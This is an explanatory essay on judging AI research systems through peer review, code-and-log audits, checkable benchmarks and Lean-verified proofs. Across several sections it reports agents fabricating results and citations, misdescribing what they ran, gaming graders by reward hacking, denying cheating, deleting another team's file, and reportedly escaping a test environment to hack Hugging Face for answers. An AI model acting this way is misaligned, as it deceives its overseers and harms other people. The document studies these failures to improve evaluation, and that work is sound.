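Zochi passed peer review at a much more selective venue. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted a Zochi paper for the main program of its annual meeting, a leading conference on language technology. The paper presents an automated way to test language models' safeguards over several turns of conversation. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 main-conference acceptances, an acceptance rate of about 20 percent. According to Intology, the paper's meta-review score of 4 placed it in the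 top 8.2 percent of submissions.

Intology submitted only this paper to the conference, so its record there is one pass from one submission. The company says it thought this contribution was valuable enough to publish and didn't want to burden reviewers, but this was also a form of selection. Intology reports that Zochi needs only days to produce a full paper, so it could have had many candidates to choose from, and one success is little evidence of the others' quality. An earlier version of the work had also appeared at an ICLR workshop, so human reviewers had already seen it.

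Intology describes Zochi as the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of this rank. Intology says people gave Zochi only a general research area, and Zochi then chose the direction, designed and programmed the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. But people made the figures, corrected formatting and minor writing errors, verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to the reviewers.

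The last two jobs, checking the results and code and replying to reviewers, matter most for the test. Checking makes the accepted paper more trustworthy, but some of the credit for that belongs to the people who did it. Replies can change the scores, and they require authors to show that they understand the objections and can answer them. The AI Scientist can't do this yet, and its workshop had no reply stage. No AI system defended its own paper in either case.

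Intology's account describes the human role in detail, but it is also a product announcement with a link to sign up for a trial. Yamada and colleagues, who have a rival system to promote, write that people steered the experiments for Zochi's earlier workshop papers. Intology says the newer version ran without human involvement until the manuscript stage. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different versions.

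A third system, Carl, had papers accepted in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR 2025. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reported that Carl's developer, the Autoscience Institute, had produced the papers with minimal human involvement. Sakana AI, citing the developer's own report, adds that people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. Reviewers on average recommended rejecting the papers, but they were accepted because the track is meant to be inclusive. An acceptance can therefore reflect a venue's purpose as much as the reviewers' opinion of the work.

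### Main conferences in 2026

There appears to be no well-documented case in 2026 of a main conference accepting a paper that an AI system wrote without human editing. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the closest case. Researchers used an AI system to extend a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. They submitted one paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a main-conference talk. The researchers had thoroughly checked the work and edited the manuscript, and they stress that they used the system as a tool.

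The lack of cases is weak evidence about what current systems can do, because the rules discourage the test. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. Developers need special permission to run the test within the rules, and those who run it without permission have good reason not to publish the results. The AI Scientist's one pass in three submissions also dates from early 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then.

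Some AI-written papers may already be passing peer review without disclosure. Sui admits that conferences usually can't detect AI contributions reliably, although they have started to try. In June 2026, NeurIPS ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 273 of them (28 percent), the detector found AI-generated text in every section it examined. An earlier check of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 flagged about 1 percent, or around 50, as AI-generated.

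We can't calculate a success rate from these figures. A text detector can't distinguish research done by AI from a person's results written up by AI. The 1 percent covers accepted papers, and there is no matching count of AI-written papers that ICLR rejected. The two percentages also come from different kinds of paper, so the gap between them doesn't show that reviewers filtered out the AI-written ones.

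*MLReplicate* (2026) ran several automated research systems on the same topics and sent the resulting 37 papers to the automated review of a conference on AI scientists, which accepted 10. Three human reviewers then assessed each of those 10. Because it reports how many papers were submitted, *MLReplicate* is more informative than a single success story, but the human reviewers saw only the papers that the automated review had accepted.

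Supporters of blind review could fix much of this without giving up the test. A developer could agree with a venue in advance on the number of submissions, draw them at random from everything the system had finished, and publish all the scores. But to estimate an acceptance rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 96 papers. That is more than twice as many as the whole workshop reviewed in 2025. With three reviews per paper and three hours per review, reviewers would spend about 860 hours.

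## The case for auditing code and logs

Machine learning experiments leave behind code, logs and result files, and some researchers think an assessor has to look at these because the paper may describe them wrongly. For example, the workshop reviewers who read The AI Scientist's paper on LSTMs could not tell that more than half of its test examples were also in the training data. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap when they examined the code.

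Human authors misreport experiments too, but they usually ran the experiments themselves and can answer questions about them. With AI agents, people often rely on the agent's report without opening the files behind it, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication*. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code for any study that an AI system carried out autonomously. This is more practical than for most human research, because an automated system can save everything it does.

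### What an auditor does

In an artifact audit, the auditor usually starts by checking each number in the paper's tables against the result files. In the guidelines for their study, Zhang and colleagues also asked reviewers to check whether the source code exists, the logs show real training runs, and the plots come from the actual results.

An auditor has to trace each number in a paper to the run it is supposed to come from, because finding the number somewhere in the files doesn't show that it supports the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a value existed would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes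 a paper that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The system had computed that number, but as an internal measure.

The auditor also compares the described method with the code. In another case from *ScientistOne*, a paper reported a score of 3,311, and reruns of the code averaged 3,214, within 3 percent of that score. But the paper described a completely different algorithm from the one in the code.

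Sometimes a report describes a procedure that never took place. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) discusses a report whose results were supposedly checked against a catalog of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalog. An AI judge still gave the report full marks because it never compared the report with the code.

The auditor looks up each reference and confirms that the title, authors and venue belong to a real publication. Last, the auditor compares the experiments that ran with the plan the system wrote beforehand. A planned baseline (an existing method used for comparison) may be missing because the system ran out of time or because the result was unwelcome. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to leave a note explaining any experiment they skipped.

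A thorough auditor also reruns the code. The same system wrote both the paper and the result files, so agreement between them doesn't prove the code produces those results.

### ResearchArena

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University ran ResearchArena, one of the largest studies of this kind. They tested three general-purpose coding agents. Claude Code ran on the language model Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. The agents wrote 117 papers, three per agent in each of 13 fields of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. The instructions required every number to match the experimental results exactly and every reference to be real.

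The team assessed each paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, scored the manuscript alone on a scale from 0 to 10. The three coding agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and logs, which produced 351 reviews. Finally, two of the study's authors went through each paper and its artifacts together, looking for false reporting and weak experiments. The table gives the results, with 39 papers per agent:

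| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

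Claude Code's manuscript scores look good, but matching the human average is weak evidence of research quality because the Stanford reviewer scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. It gave human ICLR 2025 submissions an average of 5.42, after weighting accepted and rejected papers by the conference's acceptance rate.

When the reviewers could see the artifacts, all three average scores fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue.

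What the artifacts revealed may not explain all of this fall in scores, because the reviewers and their instructions changed as well. The guidelines for the coding agents required automatic rejection for a fake reference or a mismatched number, and set the acceptance threshold at 8, while ICLR 2026 used 6. Claude Code's best paper averaged exactly 6. A better test would have the same reviewers score the same papers with and without the artifacts.

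The mismatch rates are stronger evidence, since anyone with the files can check them. They cover faults of very different severity, from a wrong setting in the text to invented results. Kimi Code's papers included some of the worst cases, such as results for baselines that the agent had never run. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but took only 4.1 hours per paper from start to finish, compared with 13 hours for Claude Code. More computing power did not help Codex, whose average score with artifacts fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when the team reran it on faster processors.

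All three models now have successors, so the percentages describe systems from early 2026. In a more recent benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity, and six of the nine agents had no papers pass. The newest systems can evidently do much better, but even the best one, GPT-6 Astra, failed on 4 of its 15 problems.

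### The missing human baseline

ResearchArena compared AI and human papers only by their manuscript scores. The team did not audit the code behind the human papers, so we can't tell whether a mismatch rate of 5 or 31 percent is high by human standards.

Human-written papers contain reporting errors. A program called statcheck recomputes p-values from other numbers in the same paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that ran it on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But statcheck can detect only numbers that contradict each other. It would miss consistent numbers from the wrong experiment, so the study's error rate isn't comparable with ResearchArena's.

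References allow a somewhat closer comparison. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked the references in 50 survey papers about AI and found fabricated ones in 4 of them, or 8 percent. That equals Codex's rate and is far below the rates for Claude Code and Kimi Code. However, ResearchArena also counted references to real publications as fabricated if their details were incorrect, and some survey authors may have used AI to write their papers. The comparison suggests that two of the three agents were worse than typical authors at citing real work, but doesn't show by how much.

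Claiming that AI systems report their research less honestly than people do requires a human baseline, but readers can decide whether to believe a particular paper without one. If the reported accuracy came from the wrong run, the paper's claim lacks support whether or not human authors make the same mistake.

### Faults that matching numbers won't reveal

Luo and colleagues studied faults that can leave a paper looking entirely normal. They tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the version of The AI Scientist that writes its own code. To keep the systems from relying on remembered results, they invented a task in which a program has to classify sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule. For example, a sequence might qualify only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

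They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing a flattering metric, and picking which experiments to report after seeing the test results. For the benchmark test, each system chose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory made more than 80 percent of its selections from the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist favored the easier datasets, but only when the list showed the best existing score on each.

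To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong, even a program that knows the rule will score only about 70 percent, so a score well above that ceiling suggests something improper. The researchers found no clear evidence that either system had trained on the test data. But both systems often used only part of the dataset, or generated their own data, without disclosing it in their papers, and this pushed some of their scores above the ceiling.

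The systems also didn't seem to choose metrics to make their results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes used a different one altogether.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose experiments. Both run several and have a language model pick the most promising. Researchers normally choose using training results and a separate validation set, and keep the test data for a final check, because the highest of several test scores is likely to be partly luck. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results only 43.5 percent of the time, down from 78.5 percent. The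 AI Scientist picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results nearly half the time.

When a paper leaves out a comparison, the number it reports can still match its results file exactly, so an auditor needs the log of the other experiments to find the omission.

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor could detect these four faults, plus undisclosed changes to the dataset. Half of the projects in their test set had a fault. The auditor classified 53.7 percent of projects correctly from the paper alone, which is little better than guessing, and 81.5 percent when it also had the logs and code.

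The improvement is large, but the test was easier than a real audit. The auditor had instructions describing each fault, and the researchers planted some of the faults because they did not occur naturally. The auditor might do worse on unfamiliar faults or on ones that a system had tried to hide. Most of its accusations could also be false when few projects are faulty. If 10 of 100 projects are faulty and the auditor is right 81.5 percent of the time on both faulty and clean projects, it would flag about 8 faulty projects and 17 clean ones. A person can still settle each accusation by looking at the code.

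Some fabrication can be detected without code or logs. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method for finding tables whose numbers fit poorly with the surrounding text and labels. The method found most of the AI-fabricated tables in its test data and raised few false alarms, so it could help editors decide which papers to examine first. It would probably miss many misattributed numbers, though, because a real result from the wrong run can look plausible.

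### How many claims hold up

An evaluation of the first version of The AI Scientist provided early evidence of how often such systems misreport their results. According to Liu and colleagues, Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart found in 2025 that coding errors had caused 5 of the system's 12 proposed experiments to fail. Of the 7 resulting papers, 4 contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. Seven papers from an old system are limited evidence about current ones, but later audits found similar faults on a larger scale.

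*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) used a coding agent to audit 144 AI-generated papers claim by claim. The agent lists every numerical result and figure label, then looks for contradictions among the paper, the code and any existing logs. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the code. Each claim is classified as verified, as one of three kinds of fabrication (in the data, the experiment or the result), or as one of two kinds of unverifiable claim. "Fabrication" here means any contradiction between the paper and the code or its output, deliberate or not.

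Of the 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50 percent, classed 21.2 percent as fabricated and could not verify the other 28.8 percent. Most of the fabrications were in the experiments. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, defined as the share of trials that reached a goal. The code generated this number instead of measuring it. It added random variation to a fixed value of 0.85, which made the result look like a measurement.

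Six AI researchers checked the audits by reviewing the fabrications that the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, or 98.6 percent, but did not look for fabrications that the agent had missed. Chen and colleagues also ran a different agent on the same 30 papers. It flagged 337 fabrications, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first found at most 53 percent of the real fabrications, so the 21.2 percent figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

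The sample included 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as the main authors. Chen and colleagues found fabrications in 59.3 percent of the accepted papers and 81.5 percent of the rejected ones. The accepted papers may have had fewer detected fabrications because less of their code was available to check, rather than because reviewers filtered out some of the worst papers. The agent could not verify 68.5 percent of the claims in accepted papers, compared with 16.5 percent in rejected ones. Chen and colleagues also report that the conference's AI reviewers, which relied mainly on the text, missed more than 85 percent of the fabrications that the audit detected.

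In *MLReplicate*, six AI systems wrote papers from specifications based on eight outstanding papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. Human reviewers saw only the 10 papers that had passed automated review, and they knew that AI systems had written all of them. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations. The rate ranged from 33 percent for one system to 100 percent for another, which had only one paper in the sample. The 59 percent figure isn't directly comparable with FabScore's, because "unsupported" covers more than mismatches with the code and the systems used older models such as GPT-4o. But it does suggest that reviewers can find many problems if they know a paper is AI-written and are asked specifically about fabrication.

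### Who audits, and what an audit leaves out

Many of these auditors were AI systems. In ResearchArena, the three agents that wrote the papers also reviewed them. The human inspectors were the study's authors, and they could see the AI reviews, so they may have been more likely to notice problems mentioned in the reviews than other problems.

The choice of AI judge can change the pass rate considerably. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company judge 30 papers from *Into the Unknown* using the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge. Both judges ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order, though the sample was small.

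Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that doesn't use a language model. It uses the words around a number to work out which result the number should refer to, then looks for that result in the files. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23 percent of the claims it examined, and the annotators could trace most of the rest. An auditor who treated every uncertified claim as false would therefore be wrong about most of them. A language model given the same evidence certified more of the valid claims, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

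Even a perfect audit would not show whether a result matters. Codex had the fewest mismatches in ResearchArena partly because its papers claimed little. Many were small pilot studies, including one that tested answers to programming questions on 12 items. *ScientistOne* describes a program that scored 0.697 on a benchmark by exploiting a gap between what the scoring code checked and what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The score passed verification because the program had achieved it.

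Zhang and colleagues left novelty out of their human inspection, reasoning that inspectors can check whether a number matches its file, while novelty is a matter of opinion. To assess FARS, Tang and colleagues combined an audit of the artifacts with expert judgments of its papers' hypotheses, experiments and contributions.

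## The case for tasks with checkable answers

An audit can show whether a paper reports its experiments honestly, but someone still has to go through the paper and its files. Some researchers avoid this by giving the system a task where a program can measure success or the answer is already known, and scoring only the outcome.

Grading takes very little time when answers are checkable. Four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on a conference paper, so 500 papers would take 6,000 hours. In October 2026 a team of physicists graded 500 answers from AI agents by comparing numbers. Experts first had to supply 50 problems with solutions. If each problem took them eight hours, the total was 400 hours, and the team can reuse the problems to test the next agent without needing more of the experts' time.

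In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that tasks with checkable answers capture all of research, but grant that automatic scoring is objective and easy to repeat. It also counts failures, whereas a developer who submits papers to conferences can announce the acceptances and not mention the rest.

### Improving a measured quantity

Much of machine learning consists of trying to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy or training time. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven problems of this kind. Both get the same starting code and the same time limit, and a program scores the results.

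The score is 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong solution that an expert wrote in advance. Suppose the starting model is 60 percent accurate and the expert's is 80 percent. An agent that reaches 75 percent would score (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75, and one that beats the expert would score above 1.

With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high. A claim that AI beats experts at research engineering therefore means little without a time limit.

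Those models are long out of date, and newer benchmarks have extended the idea. In PostTrainBench, agents get a fixed amount of time to improve small language models through further training. In MLS-Bench, they try to improve existing machine learning methods while changing only a small part of the code, and their results are compared with those of human experts. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build other agents. Kirgis and colleagues also list 2026 experiments in which agents beat human baselines, including one on how fast a small language model can be trained.

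A faster training method is useful whatever else the agent can do, so some of these scores measure real contributions. But in every case a person chose the number to improve and wrote the program that measures it.

### Reproducing a known result

Another way to get a checkable answer is to start from research people have already done. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents have to replicate 20 machine learning papers from 2024 by writing all the code themselves. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into many small yes-or-no requirements, and an AI judge decides whether each one is met.

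The requirements carry different weights. Suppose one part of a rubric gives 2 points for implementing the method correctly, 1 for running the experiment and 1 for getting the published result. An agent that does everything except get the result would score 75 percent. The partial credit is deserved, but a reader who saw only the score could easily think the finding had mostly held up.

The best agent scored 21 percent in 2025. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 27 percent for the best model. Scores are much higher on a newer test, *PHYRD* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce and extend research in theoretical physics. On 29 of its tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 140 of 153 possible points, or 92 percent, while Kimi K2.6 earned 99. The two benchmarks cover different fields, so the gap between 21 and 92 percent doesn't measure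 progress. But a model that OpenAI has since replaced already came close to the maximum score on a recent test of this kind.

A rubric can only reward or penalize what its writers thought of, so a flaw they didn't anticipate can't lower the score, however serious it is. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measures this gap by collecting experts' criticisms of AI-written papers and counting how many the rubric addresses.

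Published papers also have a problem as test material because a model trained on them may remember the methods or even the results.

### Unpublished problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tried to avoid this by asking experts for 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers nobody had published. Contributors most often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer no longer applied. Without AI, an expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day.

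One problem builds on a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and requires a similar calculation in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care near points where they are hard to solve numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. The answer is a number that would be very hard to guess, so a program can grade it.

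The team ran five agents once with web search and once without. The table gives the number of problems each solved:

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra gave 49 correct answers, and with web search it cost about $2.33 per problem. Longer tasks cost more but are still cheap. On *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, the same model at its highest setting averaged $27 and 1.7 hours per run.

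Small differences between agents are less informative. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Opus 5.5 did and three more. If the two were equally good, a 3–0 split in either direction would still happen a quarter of the time.

At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. But when Chandra and colleagues went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the contributors corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right.

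Answer keys therefore need checking, even when leading experts write them. A wrong key lowers the scores of the best systems most, because only an agent that solves the problem loses the point. If 4 of the 50 keys had stayed wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 92 percent, while a weak agent that failed those problems anyway would have lost nothing. As AI systems catch up with the experts who write the keys, errors in the keys may account for a growing share of the systems' apparent mistakes.

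The way graders find these errors can also introduce a bias. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, corrections can raise a score but never lower it. This probably made little difference in TheoPhysEval, since an agent is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as an expert. It could matter more in a multiple-choice test. Having a second expert solve every problem beforehand would avoid the bias but roughly double the work of preparing the test.

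Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to work on their problems. They also found that most agents did about as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialist papers, and concluded that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. This is useful in a research assistant, but it makes tests based on published papers harder to interpret, since a successful replication may partly reflect memory.

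### Formal proof

A program can check a formal proof without an answer key. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) and from earlier steps. The program doesn't have to be able to prove the theorem itself or assess whether the approach is sensible.

The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Ordinary peer review would have been impractical at that length, but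 volunteers certified the proof within a day.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions. Eight days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered each of them.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Here it did, because the Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording. He then asks whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. To check that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved. Several independent checkers then confirmed that the proof was valid.

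They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs, and in August 2026 Lean's developers had to deal with flaws in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an AI agent might find it easier to exploit such a flaw than to write a real proof. Breitner has seen no agent try this unless asked to.

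Joachim Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The software used to build and run it could still have bugs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision, so it helps that Lean's official kernel and checkers from other developers also accepted the Riemann proof.

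On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it proves the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour check. The new version is more than 200 times shorter, so the length of the original is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is to prove.

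Checking proofs of this size does take computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. But machine time is much easier to get than expert reviewers' time.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but an error that made a statement easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because a checker would accept the proof.

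The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the Lean check doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could still assume it did.

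Checking a statement can take a lot of expert work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system wrote the library that contains them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the important ones. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because experts had already checked its statement.

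A valid proof may also teach mathematicians very little at first. With the help of AI systems, Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof within two days of its release. The guide still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects it will take years to distill the ideas.

Formal proof has a great advantage over most benchmarks for measuring research ability, because a proof of an open conjecture is itself new knowledge. This also applies to less famous problems, such as the Erdős problem that an AI system solved in Lean. But Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof, so that result shows what the two could do together rather than Claude's ability alone.

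### Cheating and leaked answers

An agent that can see how a program scores its work may raise the score without doing the task. AI researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30 percent of its RE-Bench runs. When METR asked it to speed up a calculation, for example, the model wrote code that looked up the answer the grader had already computed.

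More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes both tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

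GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The scenarios are mostly ordinary office and programming work, so the rates on research tasks could be quite different.

Differences this large could change how we read a benchmark score. Suppose two agents each pass 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks and cheat as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 did in Gray Swan's test. Even if every instance of cheating produced a pass, the first agent would have solved at least 69 percent of the tasks honestly, while the second might have solved only 19 percent that way.

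Agents don't reliably admit to cheating when asked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. So someone has to inspect the logs, at least for the highest scores, which brings back some of the work automatic scoring was meant to save.

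Agents may also look for the answers. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Chandra and colleagues checked for this by searching their agents' logs for escapes from the version without web access, and found none.

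Answers can leak without any cheating if the test ends up in a model's training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes, and the errors in the physicists' solutions show that even careful experts make some. TheoPhysEval's problems are public, so other physicists can find errors more easily, but the test is less trustworthy for future models. One compromise is to publish each set of problems after using it and then write new ones, though this requires a steady supply of experts.

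### Do the scores predict open-ended research?

Even an honest score on a fresh test may be weak evidence of general research ability. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned the question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, current agents tend to pick uninteresting problems and, when a problem is too hard, are not good at finding an easier one that is still worth solving. They offer these as impressions rather than measurements. They also note that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, despite being so good at the calculations.

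In their survey of automated research, Kong and colleagues similarly find that AI does best on structured tasks with an outside check, and much worse on open-ended ones that call for new ideas or scientific judgment.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not look up their findings, and few people could have known the questions better than these reviewers.

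The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agent had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers also warned the agent about many of the problems that the authors later found, and they never recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research. A benchmark that scores one well-defined task at a time would probably miss this weakness.

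Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, they saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since and might do better.

Supporters of checkable tasks can reply that an agent must be able to write code and run experiments to do machine learning research. A low score on such tasks is therefore good evidence that a system isn't ready to work alone. A high score is weaker evidence that it is ready, and it becomes less useful as more systems reach the ceiling. Another reason for caution is that *ScientistOne* found that systems with similar task scores can differ in how sound their papers are.

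No 2026 study appears to have tested many systems on both tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work, then correlated the results. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws its tasks from real researchers' sessions, which should make them more realistic, but its scores still need to be compared with success in open-ended work.

Such a study would take a lot of work. If the true correlation were 0.6, researchers would need about 20 systems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. The systems would also need to be about the same age, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A sample of old and new systems could therefore show a strong correlation even if benchmark scores didn't help researchers choose between two current ones. Each system would have to complete several research projects, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, grading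 one project in depth takes an expert days.

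## The case for measuring effects on research progress

Papers and benchmark scores are proxies for what people want from research, which is to learn more and to learn it sooner. Another way to test an AI system is to give it to researchers and see whether their work goes faster or further. Such a test could show that a system that can't write a decent paper still saves researchers weeks of debugging, or that a system that writes hundreds of passable papers only gives them more to read.

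Measuring effects on research progress takes into account the time spent checking. Suppose an agent writes code that would have taken a researcher ten hours, and the researcher then spends twelve hours finding its mistakes. The code might count as a success on a benchmark, but the project has lost two hours. The drawback is that this test measures people and AI working together, so a large speed-up doesn't mean the system could do research alone.

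AI companies are well placed to try this, because they use their own systems heavily and keep detailed records.

### What OpenAI measured

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

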